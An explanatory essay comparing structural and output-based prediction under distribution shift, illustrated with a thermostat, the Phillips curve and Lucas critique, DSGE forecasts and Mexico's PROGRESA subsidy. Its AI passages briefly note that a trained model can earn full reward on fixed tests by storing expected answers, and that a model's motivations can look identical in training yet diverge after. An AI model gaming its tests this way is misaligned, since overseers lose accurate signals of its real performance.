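# Predicting a system from the process that made it or from its outputs

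## Two ways to predict a system

People predict systems in two broad ways. One is to model what produces a system's behavior and work out what it will do. The other is to find a pattern in its past behavior and extend it. Astronomers today compute eclipses from the law of gravitation and the positions of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon. Babylonian astronomers, who had no such law, predicted eclipses using a cycle of about 18 years that they had noticed in old records.

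A process model represents what produces a system's behavior, and its user predicts the behavior by computing from it. An output model is fitted to observed behavior without representing what produces it. Both need data and can use the same statistical techniques, but they differ in what their parts represent. For example, modern eclipse calculations include a number for the mass of the Moon, while the 18-year cycle the Babylonians used to predict eclipses represented only a regularity in their records.

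The choice between the two methods matters most under distribution shift, when the prediction must hold in conditions that differ from those the data came from.

### What different fields call them

Economists call process models structural and output models reduced-form. In *Structural Models*, Galiani and Pantano (2021) take "structure" to mean invariance to changes in the environment. Their basic example is a person who divides her time between work and leisure to get the mix of free time and purchases she likes best. A structural economist estimates her preferences and her wage, then computes how many hours she would work under a new arrangement. Often the full model isn't needed. To learn how wages affect hours, an economist can observe hours as wages vary for outside reasons. But Galiani and Pantano argue that the full model may be necessary to predict the effect of a tax with complicated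 brackets that nobody in the data has ever paid.

"Reduced form" also has a stricter sense. Haile (2021) explains in *Structural vs. Reduced Form* that an economist gets a reduced form by solving a structural model, so that each outcome depends only on outside factors and unobserved influences. A reduced form in this sense presupposes a process model. Haile considers most current uses of the term wrong or incoherent and would call a plain summary of relations in the data "descriptive". The loose usage, which corresponds to an output model, is still common.

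Biologists distinguish mechanistic models from phenomenological ones. Connolly, Keith and colleagues (2017), in *Process, Mechanism, and Modeling in Macroecology*, divide mechanistic models further. They reserve "mechanistic" for models built from component parts and their interactions, and use "process-based" for models of the events that change a system's state. The logistic equation, in which a population grows more slowly as it fills its environment, represents births and deaths but not individual animals, so they call it process-based rather than mechanistic. Both kinds of model represent causes, and both are process models in the broad sense.

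Connolly and colleagues also point to a practical advantage. A biologist can measure the temperatures an organism tolerates without knowing where the species lives, then use them to predict where it lives. The coefficients of a regression of species sightings on climate have no meaning outside that regression, so nobody can measure them separately.

### Shaping process, present mechanism and outputs

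"Process" can mean the shaping process, which is the history that made a system, such as natural selection, upbringing, or training. It can also mean the present mechanism, which is the parts and rules that now produce the system's behavior, whatever history put them there. Outputs are the behavior itself.

Students of animal behavior have long kept these apart. The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen distinguished questions about an animal's mechanisms, its development, the function of its behavior and its evolutionary history. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, a research outline on machine behavior, applies the same four questions to intelligent machines. A prediction "from the process" draws on different information in different fields:

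| System | Shaping process | Present mechanism | Outputs | What a "process" prediction usually uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An economy | How people acquired their tastes and how institutions arose | Preferences, technology, budgets, policy rules | Prices, employment, hours worked | Present mechanism |
| An evolved organism | Natural selection | Genes, nerves, hormones | Observed traits and behavior | Shaping process |
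| A trained AI system | Training data and the scores that training favors | The system's internal numbers and the computation they perform | Text and actions | Shaping process |

Structural economists take preferences as given and rarely ask where they came from. Evolutionary biologists may predict a behavior from what selection would have favored, without knowing anything about the nerves involved. Predictions about AI systems from their training are more like the biologists' than the economists', so the success of structural models in economics is only indirect evidence that such predictions will work.

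A complete description of a system's present mechanism would make its history unnecessary for prediction. Formally, a description of a system's state is sufficient when the full history adds no further information about the future (Xu, 2026, *DSGE as a Structured World Model*). History is useful when nobody can describe the mechanism well enough to compute predictions from it, as is usually the case with brains and large AI systems. It is a weaker guide than the mechanism because several mechanisms can be compatible with the same history. For example, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on predicting AI motivations, points out that different motivations can produce identical behavior during training and very different behavior afterward.

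### The comparison in formal terms

The data come from an environment e, and the prediction is about an environment e′. Each observation pairs some circumstances x with a behavior y. The output model uses the data from e to estimate p(y|x), the probability of each behavior given the circumstances. Its user then applies the same p(y|x) in e′.

For the process model, write

y = g(x, s, u; θ)

where s is whatever differs between the environments, such as a tax rule, u collects unobserved influences, and θ stands for parameters that the modeler assumes will stay fixed. The modeler estimates θ from the data of e or measures it separately, replaces s with its new value s′, and recomputes y.

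Xu shows that if θ stays fixed, a model that has captured g predicts correctly in the new environment, while a model fitted to the old relation errs by the difference between g(x, s′, u; θ) and g(x, s, u; θ). Economists call this argument the Lucas critique when it is applied to changes of policy. Xu adds that when a system contains people who look ahead, the modeler has to solve again for their behavior and cannot just replace one number with another, because these people respond to the whole expected future of a rule.

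*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) explains that θ should stay fixed because an intervention on one variable leaves alone the mechanisms that set the others. For instance, alcohol may affect brain activity differently in different people, while the step from certain brain signals to reaction time is the same in all of them. But that θ stays fixed is an assumption. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) defines structural equations as ones that the modeler *assumes* will answer questions about what would happen if something changed. The modeler must also know what has changed, since otherwise there is no s′ to put in.

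The output model instead depends on p(y|x) being the same in both environments. Under covariate shift, the circumstances change but p(y|x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and used at night. Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because p(y|x) is what such a model tries to estimate.

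Covariate shift can also cause prediction errors. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that if e′ contains circumstances that never occurred in e, the data from e do not constrain p(y|x) at all in those circumstances. The output model's predictions there come from the shape of the curve that someone chose to fit.

A policy can cause concept shift just by setting x. Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, describes the popular way of judging policies, which is to look up the average y that went with a given x in past data. In Haile's example of this approach, a researcher compares many markets, finds that more of a good sells where its price is higher, and concludes that raising the price raises sales. Strong demand can push up price and sales together, so the pattern may work well for predicting sales from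 prices in similar markets, but it doesn't show what happens when a government imposes a higher price.

### Three sources of error

Suppose first that nothing changes between e and e′. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, sets out the standard decomposition of the expected squared error of a prediction:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of prediction error that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias comes from misspecification, an error in the model's assumed form that more data will not remove. Variance comes from estimating the model on a limited sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

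Bias and variance trade off against each other, so the truer model does not always predict better. Shmueli takes a case where y really depends on two variables, x₁ and x₂, and asks when a model that leaves out x₂ has the smaller expected error. If σ² is the variance of the noise and β₂ the true effect of x₂, the shorter model wins when

σ² > β₂² × R

where R is the variation in x₂ across the sample that x₁ does not account for. That happens with noisy data, a small effect, two variables that move together, or a small sample. A process model with many correct parts can therefore lose to a crude output model if the modeler has to estimate every part from scanty data. Independent measurements, of the sort that Connolly and colleagues describe, are one way around the problem.

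The other persistent risk for process models is misspecification. *Interactive effects of multiple stressors vary with consumer interactions*, a modeling study of seagrass under several stresses at once, acknowledges that its equations leave out photo-inhibition, the slowing of photosynthesis in very strong light. As a result, its predictions may not match real meadows.

Distribution shift is the third source of error. Theorists usually bound a model's error in e′ by its error in e plus a measure of how much the two environments differ, as Chen and Xia explain. Xu's experiments give an idea of how large the extra term can be. Xu trained neural networks on economies simulated with DSGE models, which are structural models of households, firms and policy subject to random shocks. Under ordinary conditions, the networks' normalized error was about 0.004 to 0.08. Under shocks of five standard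 deviations, the error of the most flexible networks reached 3 to 4. Training the same networks on data that the structural models had generated for rare states and untried policies roughly halved the error under extreme shocks. When a new policy moved the economy into unfamiliar states, this training cut the error by a factor of 10 to 280.

The correct answers in that experiment came from the structural models themselves, so the models could not be wrong about the economy. The figures therefore show how much a structural model helps when it is correct. Xu found that even a simplified, first-order version of the correct model did not close the gap.

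### A worked example

A thermostat holds a house at 20°C. The heating needs 0.2 kW for each degree of difference between inside and outside, less 0.5 kW that sunlight contributes. With T for the outside temperature, the heating power is

P = 0.2 × (20 − T) − 0.5 = 3.5 − 0.2T

One analyst builds the output model by recording power and outside temperature and fitting a straight line to them, which recovers 3.5 − 0.2T exactly. A second analyst builds the process model from the physics of heat loss, using the correct figure of 0.2 but forgetting the sunlight. This gives P = 0.2 × (setting − T), which is always 0.5 kW too high at the old setting.

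Now someone raises the setting by D degrees. The true power rises by 0.2D. The output model has no term for the setting, so its prediction stays where it was and is 0.2D too low. The process model follows the change correctly and remains 0.5 kW too high. The errors are equal when 0.2D = 0.5, that is, when D = 2.5, and the process model is the better one only beyond that point. With 5°C outside, the figures in kilowatts are:

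| Setting | True power | Output model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 22°C | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 22.5°C | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 25°C | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Both analysts have enough data, so which one predicts better depends only on misspecification and distribution shift. The kind of shift matters as much as its size. If the weather turns colder and nobody touches the thermostat, the output model stays exact, because the relation between power and outside temperature has not changed. The same logic applies to a real case in soil science, where *Current controversies on mechanisms controlling soil carbon storage* describes data-driven or only partly mechanistic models as probably the most effective tools for forecasts of a few years to decades.

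The example also illustrates identifiability, the question of whether the available data could, in principle, single out one value of an unknown quantity. The setting never varied in the records, so the records fit equally well with any effect of the setting on power. More records at 20°C would not help. The second analyst gets the effect from outside the records, from the physical principle that only the difference in temperature counts. (A related difficulty arises with human preferences, since different preferences can lead to the same choices.)

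Here the two analysts would do best to cooperate. The old records show that the process model's predictions are 0.5 kW too high. Once the analysts subtract that amount, the predictions are exact at every setting, provided the sunlight stays the same.

### Held-out data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Held-out data are data that a modeler keeps back while fitting a model and uses only to test it. With 1,000 days of heating records, an analyst might fit the line to 800 and check it against the other 200. This check is needed because a flexible model can match even the chance features of the records it was fitted to and still predict badly. *Ensemble Learning with Statistical and Structural Models* (2020) distinguishes out-of-sample data, which come from the same distribution as the training data, from out-of-domain data, which do not. Ordinary held-out data are only out-of-sample,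 so they do not test how well a model predicts outside the training distribution. On 200 held-out days at 20°C, the output model has no error and the process model is off by 0.5 kW, so an analyst choosing by that test would pick the worse model for a setting of 25°C. Xu objects to the standard test of learned models on the same grounds.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The models are mostly language models, which are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict how documents such as news articles, computer code and forum conversations continue, as Anthropic's *Persona selection model* explains. Fine-tuning starts from the weights that pretraining produced. A developer who wants a medical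 assistant might collect several thousand good answers to patients' questions and adjust the weights until the model gives similar answers. The dataset is tiny compared with the pretraining data, but it can change the model's behavior even on subjects the dataset doesn't cover.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as writing a program, and a person, an automatic test or another model gives the attempt a score, called reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. The model's own attempts serve as its training data, so the developer does not have to supply correct answers for it to imitate. The developer controls those attempts only through the choice of tasks and scores. If the score comes from a fixed set of tests, a program that stores the expected answers can earn as much reward as one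 that solves the problem.

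## Inflation and unemployment before and after a change of policy

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared wage growth and unemployment in Britain over almost a century and found that wages had risen faster when fewer people were out of work. Other economists found similar relations between price inflation and unemployment, and these became known as Phillips curves. In its simple form, a Phillips curve is an output model, a line fitted to past pairs of inflation and unemployment.

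Many people took the curve to mean that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Hurtado's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* describes a common account of the 1970s, in which policymakers saw a favorable trade-off between output and inflation in their data and tried to use it. They got the inflation but less output than they expected, and when they estimated the trade-off again, it had become much worse.

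### Lucas's argument

Robert Lucas explained in 1976 how this could happen. Workers and firms make decisions based on what they expect. A union negotiating next year's wage forecasts next year's prices, which depend partly on what the central bank will do, so the wage it asks for depends on the policy it expects. An economist who fits an equation to such decisions gets coefficients that reflect the policy in force at the time. If the policy changes and people notice, their forecasts and decisions change, and so do the coefficients.

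The expectations-augmented Phillips curve makes the argument concrete. With inflation π, expected inflation πᵉ and unemployment u, all in percent, let

π = πᵉ − 0.5 × (u − 5)

Unemployment is 5% when people forecast inflation correctly. It falls below 5% only when inflation exceeds their forecast, because wages agreed in advance are then cheap for employers, who hire more.

Suppose the central bank has long aimed at 2% inflation and missed by small random amounts. People expect 2%, so all the records lie on the line

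π = 2 − 0.5 × (u − 5) = 4.5 − 0.5u

An economist who fits a line to the records recovers it exactly. On this line, inflation of 3% goes with unemployment of 3%. The government decides that this is a good bargain and holds inflation at 3%. If people expect whatever inflation was last year, the result is:

| Year | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment on the fitted line | Actual unemployment |
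|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| First year | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second year and after | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The output model predicts unemployment correctly for one year, but its predictions are two points too low in every later year. To keep unemployment at 3%, the government would have to surprise people every year, with inflation of 3%, then 4%, then 5%. If it announced the policy of 3% inflation in advance and people believed it, unemployment would not fall even in the first year. A process model must therefore also include a correct account of how expectations adjust. If it assumed that they adjust instantly, its prediction of unemployment in the first year would be off by two points.

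Under the new policy the records lie on π = 5.5 − 0.5u, so the intercept has moved and the slope has not. Other changes of policy alter more of the equation. Suppose the bank keeps its 2% average but lets half of each year's miss carry over into the next year. People who understand this expect 2 + 0.5 × (last year's inflation − 2), and the fitted equation becomes

π = 3.5 + 0.5 × (last year's inflation) − 0.5u

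Last year's inflation had no effect in the old records but now has a coefficient of 0.5, even though workers and firms respond to surprises just as they did before.

### Are the "deep" parameters stable?

Lucas proposed modeling expectations explicitly and estimating what economists call deep parameters. These are quantities that should stay the same when policy changes, such as how people value leisure and future consumption and what firms can produce. DSGE models, which many central banks use, are built this way.

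Whether policy affects a parameter is an empirical question. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, point out that a model of forward-looking people can be wrong about what people want, what constrains them, or how they form expectations. In any of these cases, its parameters may shift when policy does. An output model may remain accurate if policy changes have been small, or if people forecast by extrapolating from the past.

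Estrella and Fuhrer tested both kinds of model on American data from 1966 to 1997. The backward-looking model predicted inflation and output from their own past values and past interest rates. The forward-looking model used equations that other economists had derived from the choices of households and firms, and it replaced most of the past values with expected future ones. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed how it set monetary policy. An equation for its interest rate, fitted to data up to that point, had a typical error of 0.77 percentage points before the change and 1.85 after.

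The backward-looking equations fitted much better. They accounted for 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of the variation in output relative to the economy's capacity, while the forward-looking equations accounted for practically none of either. Their parameters also looked more stable. The researchers compared each model's fit with and without allowing its parameters to change at the breaks. For the backward-looking model, a difference in fit as large as the one observed would arise by chance between 19% and 66% of the time, depending on where they placed the breaks. For the forward-looking model, the chance was always below one in a million. Allowing that model's shocks to persist from quarter to quarter raised the chance, but it stayed below 5% for every set of breaks.

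These results do not make the backward-looking model safe for policy advice. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the date of the break instead of fixing it in advance, they rejected that model's stability as well, though less strongly. The simple forward-looking model failed entirely because its intercepts had shifted, and it fitted too badly for the test to show whether its other parameters had changed. Still, the study shows that deriving a model from people's choices does not guarantee its stability.

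### How large is the Lucas effect?

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, examined why the backward-looking model could look stable if Lucas was right and the Federal Reserve changed its behavior. He simulated economies where Lucas's argument holds by construction, because the simulated people look ahead, know the central bank's rule and recognize at once when it changes. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under one rule and 120 under another. The two rules resembled estimates of the Federal Reserve's behavior before and after about 1980. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and tested whether its coefficients had changed at the known date of the switch.

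The test gives a false alarm in 5% of samples where no change occurred. Across 18 combinations of economy, rules and equation, with 5,000 samples for each, it detected the real change in a median of 6% of samples and at most 15.8%. The coefficients had moved little because spending in these economies, as in most estimates for the United States, responds only weakly to interest rates, so a different rule for setting rates does not change the course of output and inflation very much. When Rudebusch roughly doubled that response, the highest detection rate rose to 45%.

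The simulations left out changes in constant terms, such as a new inflation target. Rudebusch calls the effect of such changes obvious, and one of them made the fitted line fail in the example above. The finding of a small effect therefore applies only to changes in how strongly a central bank reacts to events, within the range of past experience.

It may not apply even to all of those. By some estimates, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by less than one point for each extra point of inflation before 1980. The simulated economies are unstable under such a rule, so Rudebusch strengthened the response to 1.1 points. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, kept a weak response, which in their model allows more than one path for the economy. They found that the change of rule did change both the coefficients of a backward-looking model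 and the size of its errors. Much of the disagreement may therefore result from how each study represents policy before 1980.

### A modern model in the 1970s

Hurtado asked whether policymakers in the 1970s would have done better with a modern structural model. The test used the DSGE model that Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published in 2007, which became a standard at central banks. Hurtado estimated it on American data for 1948–1967, then added one year of data at a time and computed at each step the effect of cutting interest rates by one percentage point.

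With data up to 1967, the DSGE model implied that the cut would raise output twice as much as inflation in the first year, and about 2.5 times as much on average over three years. With data up to 1973, after the monetary expansion of the early 1970s, those ratios were 1 and 1.4. The trade-off in a simple Phillips curve estimated on the same growing sample worsened at about the same time. Policymakers using the DSGE model would have seen a good trade-off, acted on it and then seen it worsen, much as they did with the Phillips curve.

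The model rules out a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, so using it would have kept policymakers from expecting 3% unemployment forever. Hurtado doubts that this would have mattered much, because Paul Samuelson attributed the expansion to the short-term aim of re-electing President Nixon in 1972.

Most of the shift came from four parameters, several of which should be deep. For example, the estimated response of labor supply to wages rose from 1.71 in the sample ending in 1970 to 2.48 in the sample ending in 1973. Hurtado does not claim that monetary policy caused the change, since much else happened in those years. But a simulation by Chang, Kim and Schorfheide shows that misspecification can produce this pattern. They generated data from an economy of households with different incomes and wealth, then fitted a model with a single representative household. The model's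 estimates of preferences and technology changed with government policy, although the true preferences and technology had not.

### Forecasting contests

Smets and Wouters had won attention for DSGE models partly by forecasting with them. Economists usually compare such forecasts with those of a vector autoregression, or VAR, an output model that predicts each of several variables from recent values of all of them. A Bayesian VAR also pulls its many coefficients toward values chosen beforehand, to avoid fitting noise in the data. Smets and Wouters found that their model forecast well compared with both kinds of VAR.

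In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) repeated the comparison for 1992 to 2006, giving the models only the data available on each forecast date. They also included the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, which combine models with judgment. The DSGE model had the smallest errors for growth and inflation in almost every case, but the staff forecast inflation better at very short horizons.

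All three methods nevertheless forecast badly. Beyond the current quarter, the DSGE forecasts accounted for at most 2% of the variation in inflation. Six quarters ahead, the typical error was 0.22 percentage points in quarterly inflation, or about 0.9 points at an annual rate, so a range containing the outcome 95% of the time would span 3.6 points. Always forecasting the period's average inflation did about as well as using the DSGE model, although no forecaster could have known that average in advance.

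*Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi, 2013) added simpler models to the comparison. An autoregression predicts a variable from its own past alone, a random walk predicts that it will stay at its latest value, and the third model is a VAR with only three variables. The table gives the DSGE model's typical error in percentage points per quarter and the other models' errors as multiples of it, so a multiple below 1 means that model forecast better than the DSGE model.

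| Forecast | DSGE error | Autoregression | Small VAR | Bayesian VAR | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, 1 quarter ahead | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Output growth, 4 quarters | 0.46 | 1.15 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.43 |
| Output growth, 8 quarters | 0.51 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 1.11 | 1.45 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 0.19 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters | 0.26 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.80 | 0.83 |
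| Inflation, 8 quarters | 0.31 | 0.88 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 0.84 |

The Bayesian VAR was a weak benchmark, so earlier comparisons with it had made DSGE models look better than they were. The autoregression was clearly better than the DSGE model at forecasting inflation a year or two ahead, while the difference in their accuracy on output growth was not statistically significant.

Even that result depended on how much old data the models used. The figures in the table come from models fitted to the latest 20 years. When Gürkaynak and colleagues used all the earlier data as well, the DSGE model's error for inflation eight quarters ahead fell from 0.31 to 0.26, while the autoregression's rose from about 0.27 to 0.40. The longer samples include more of the high inflation of the 1970s, which may have pulled the autoregression's forecasts too high.

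Such tests are also not strictly out-of-sample. Smets and Wouters designed their model after seeing data up to 2004, so most of the test period had already influenced their choices. Gürkaynak and colleagues found that the model's inflation forecasts got worse relative to those of the simpler competing models toward the end of the period.

### Why forecasts under a stable policy are a poor test

Edge and Gürkaynak argue that a model's forecasting record in a calm period is a poor measure of its value for policy. If a central bank foresees inflation and raises interest rates enough to stop it, only the changes it did not foresee remain in the data. Neither a correct model of the economy nor a wrong one that treats inflation as a constant plus noise can then forecast those changes. Similarly, a record of the indoor temperature in a house with a good thermostat does not show what the heating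 does.

In the Phillips curve example, a good record under one policy does not show which model will predict well under another. The fitted line and the expectations-augmented curve make identical predictions under the 2% policy, but their predictions of unemployment differ by two percentage points once the policy changes. Tests that span a change of policy, such as those of Estrella and Fuhrer, are more informative, but there are few such changes to study.

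### When responses to past surprises are enough

Economists may not need a full structural model to compare policies. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) prove that in a broad class of models, the measured effects of policy shocks are enough. A policy shock is a deviation from the central bank's usual rule that either takes effect at once or is announced now for a later date.

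The proof assumes that people care about the present and expected future path of interest rates but not about why rates follow that path. If so, an economist can imitate a new rule by adding shocks to the old one. The shocks must make interest rates follow the new rule today and make people expect rates to follow it later.

A two-year case with invented numbers shows the method. The central bank's rule has been to raise its interest rate by one point for each point of inflation, and an economist wants to know what would happen if it raised the rate by two. A jump in costs hits the economy. All figures are percentage points:

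| | Inflation, year 1 | Interest rate, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 | Interest rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost jump under the old rule | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Effect of a one-point immediate shock | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of a one-point shock announced for year 2 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Cost jump plus 1.5 immediate and 1 announced | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the interest rate is twice inflation in both years, as the new rule requires. The economist found the sizes of the two shocks by solving two equations, one for each year, without having to estimate anyone's preferences.

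The announced shock is essential. An older method, which Sims and Zha proposed in 1995, uses only immediate shocks and applies a new one each year. Here it would need a shock of 2 points in the first year and 1 in the second. The interest rate would again be twice inflation in both years, but first-year inflation would be 2 instead of 1.5. The half-point difference is the Lucas effect, which this method misses because nobody in the first year expects tighter policy in the second.

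In practice the economist would need evidence on the effects of shocks announced for every future date, which is scarce. McKay and Wolf therefore choose the combination of available shocks that comes closest to the new rule. They tried this with two well-known sets of estimates for the United States, one of short-lived changes in interest rates and one of gradual changes. For a fall in investment, they could imitate four of five alternative policies quite accurately, the exception being a policy of holding the interest rate fixed.

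The approach is a compromise between a process model and an output model. It leaves most of the economy's workings unmodeled, but it needs causal estimates, which cannot be obtained from ordinary records of inflation and interest rates alone. It also assumes that people respond only to the path of interest rates, which fails if they treat the central bank's decisions as evidence of something only the bank knows. Finally, it assumes that effects are proportional to the size of the shock, whatever the state of the economy. This last assumption is reasonable for comparing ways of smoothing out booms and recessions. McKay and Wolf caution that it is unlikely to hold for a change in the inflation target, and the attempt to lower unemployment through permanently higher inflation was a change of that kind.

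## Predicting the effect of a school subsidy in a new place

A change in monetary policy affects a whole country, so nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The effect of a social program is easier to measure, because a government can offer the program to randomly chosen villages and compare them with the rest. Economists can then try to predict that effect using only data from the villages without the program.

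Starting in 1997, Mexico's PROGRESA program offered poor rural families a monthly grant for each child who attended school regularly. The grants rose with the child's grade, from 70 pesos in grade 3 to 225 for a boy and 255 for a girl in grade 9 (ten pesos were then worth about one US dollar). A family's grants totaled 20–25% of its income. The first phase covered 506 villages. In 320 of them, chosen at random, eligible families began receiving money in the fall of 1998, while the other 186 served as a control group.

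Public school was already free, so the price of schooling had never varied between families. An output model fitted to past attendance therefore had no earlier subsidies to extrapolate from.

### Turning a grant into a lower wage

Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, found a substitute for the missing subsidies in the wages that children could earn. Suppose a family has an income of y apart from the child's earnings, and the child could earn w. Let s be 1 if the child attends school and 0 if the child works. The family can then spend

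c = y + w(1 − s)

A grant of g for attendance changes this to

c = y + w(1 − s) + gs = (y + g) + (w − g)(1 − s)

The last expression describes a family without a grant whose income is higher by g and whose child's wage is lower by g. If such families already exist, their children's attendance shows what the grant would do.

Take a family with the median figures in the data, an income of 660 pesos a month and a possible wage of 550 for the child. The daughter is about to enter grade 7, which carries a grant of 210. Her family's stand-in is one with an income of 870 and a possible wage of 340:

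| Money to spend each month | Daughter works | Daughter attends school |
|---|---|---|
| The family without the grant | 1,210 | 660 |
| The family with the grant | 1,210 | 870 |
| The stand-in, which has no grant | 1,210 | 870 |

The last two families face the same choice. If they also value schooling equally, they are equally likely to send their daughters to school. Writing φ(y, w) for the share of children who attend among families with income y and child wage w, the predicted effect is

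φ(y + g, w − g) − φ(y, w)

Todd and Wolpin estimated φ from 829 children aged 12 to 15 in the control villages. For each child they averaged the attendance of other control children whose families had about the right income and wage, giving more weight to closer matches. They used the process model only to determine which families to compare, and they did not have to estimate anyone's preferences or assume a formula for them.

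However, the method works only where stand-ins exist. Monthly wages in the villages ranged from 330 to 1,320 pesos. A girl in grade 9 who could earn 550 would need a stand-in who could earn 295, which is below that range. Todd and Wolpin had to leave out 10–11% of the children for lack of comparable families. When they tried a grant 50% larger, they had to leave out 38% of the girls and 64% of the boys.

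The method also assumes that the grant matters to families only as money, and that families facing different wages do not otherwise differ in how much they value schooling. Nobody assigned the wages at random, so the second assumption could easily be false. If villages with low wages also had worse schools, the method would underestimate the effect of a grant.

### Predicted and measured effects

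The experiment then supplied the correct answers. Effects are in percentage points of enrollment:

| Children | Measured effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boys 12–13 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Boys 14–15 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| Boys 12–15 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Girls 12–13 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Girls 14–15 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Girls 12–15 | 11.3 | 8.9 |

The method correctly predicted that girls would respond much more than boys, and its figures for girls are fairly close. The overall figure for boys is close only because two large errors cancel out. The predictions come within 30% of the measured effects in only three of the six rows, although Todd and Wolpin write that they usually do. Some of the error may be due to chance, since each two-year age group had only about 200 control children.

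Another likely source of error is the assumption that a child who is not in school is working, since many were doing neither. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, studied landless families from the same villages. Among the 15-year-old girls in these families, 40% attended school and 16% worked for pay, which leaves 44% at home.

The stand-in is wrong for these girls. If the daughter in the example stays at home, her family gets neither the wage nor the grant and has 660 pesos to spend, while the stand-in family would have 870. The real family has 210 pesos less than if she went to school, but the stand-in family loses nothing, so the stand-in understates how much the grant encourages schooling. This may be why the prediction for girls of 14 and 15 is five points too low. Todd and Wolpin show that no other adjustment of income and wage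 makes the two families match. Once a child has a third option, the economist has to assume a form for the family's preferences and estimate them.

Todd and Wolpin had done this in the 2003 study with a much larger process model, which they estimated from families that had not received grants. In the model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each school-age child will study, work or stay at home. Parents value their children's schooling and help at home, as well as the family's spending, and the model includes a penalty for living far from a secondary school. Differences in children's wages again take the place of the missing subsidies.

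The larger model can predict effects that the matching method cannot, such as the effect of a bonus for finishing ninth grade, or of the grants on family size over decades. It also accounts for the fact that children with good wage offers are more likely to take jobs. Todd and Wolpin estimate that the average offer was only about a third of what working children earned, whereas the matching method assumed that every child could earn a day laborer's wage. But the larger model needs many more assumptions, and Todd and Wolpin chose the exact form of the parents' preferences partly by how well it fitted the data.

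### A rematch with machine learning

Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, compared the predictions of five output models with the published forecasts of this dynamic model. Two, CART and C4.5, are single decision trees, which sort children by a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest combines the predictions of many such trees, and Adaboost adds trees one at a time to correct earlier mistakes. LASSO is a regression that drops weak predictors. Chen fitted all five to families without grants and used them to predict 1998 attendance among families with grants.

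On this test all five beat the structural model. Chen also ran a long-run simulation, in which each method had to reproduce a family's history from the year of the marriage, using only what was known at that time. There the structural model did best. The table gives average errors over eight groups of children, in percentage points of attendance. The long-run figures are for the control villages in 1997:

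| Method | Attendance with grants, average error | Long-run simulation, average error | Long-run simulation, largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic structural model | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| CART | 2.5 | 12.8 | 38.7 |
| C4.5 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 12.8 |
| LASSO | 2.3 | 7.4 | 21.1 |
| Random forest | 2.2 | 10.0 | 32.9 |
| Adaboost | 2.2 | 9.3 | 20.2 |

The output models did better in the first column because of two small groups, 66 girls and 96 boys, made up of older children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. The structural model's predictions for these groups were 7 and 8 points too high. In the four groups that cover all 12- to 15-year-olds and those of them who were behind in school, its average error was 0.9 points, against 3.2 for Adaboost. With only 66 girls, chance alone would typically shift the attendance rate by about six points. The groups also overlap, so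 these children count more than once in the average. Chen also used a slightly larger sample than Todd and Wolpin, so the methods were not tested on exactly the same children.

A more basic problem is that Chen tested how well the models predicted attendance, while a government wants to know how much the grants change it. In Chen's models the grant could matter only as extra household income, and none of them included the wage a child could earn. Neither single tree predicted any effect of the grants. CART did not use income, so it would have made the same forecast if the program had paid nothing. Its forecast for girls aged 12 to 15 was still only 4 points too high. In the same villages a year earlier, before the grants, its figure for girls of that age had been 7 points too high, and the error shrank because the grants raised attendance.

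Chen concludes that the Lucas critique may matter little for cash grants. The test cannot support this conclusion, because a method that ignored the policy passed.

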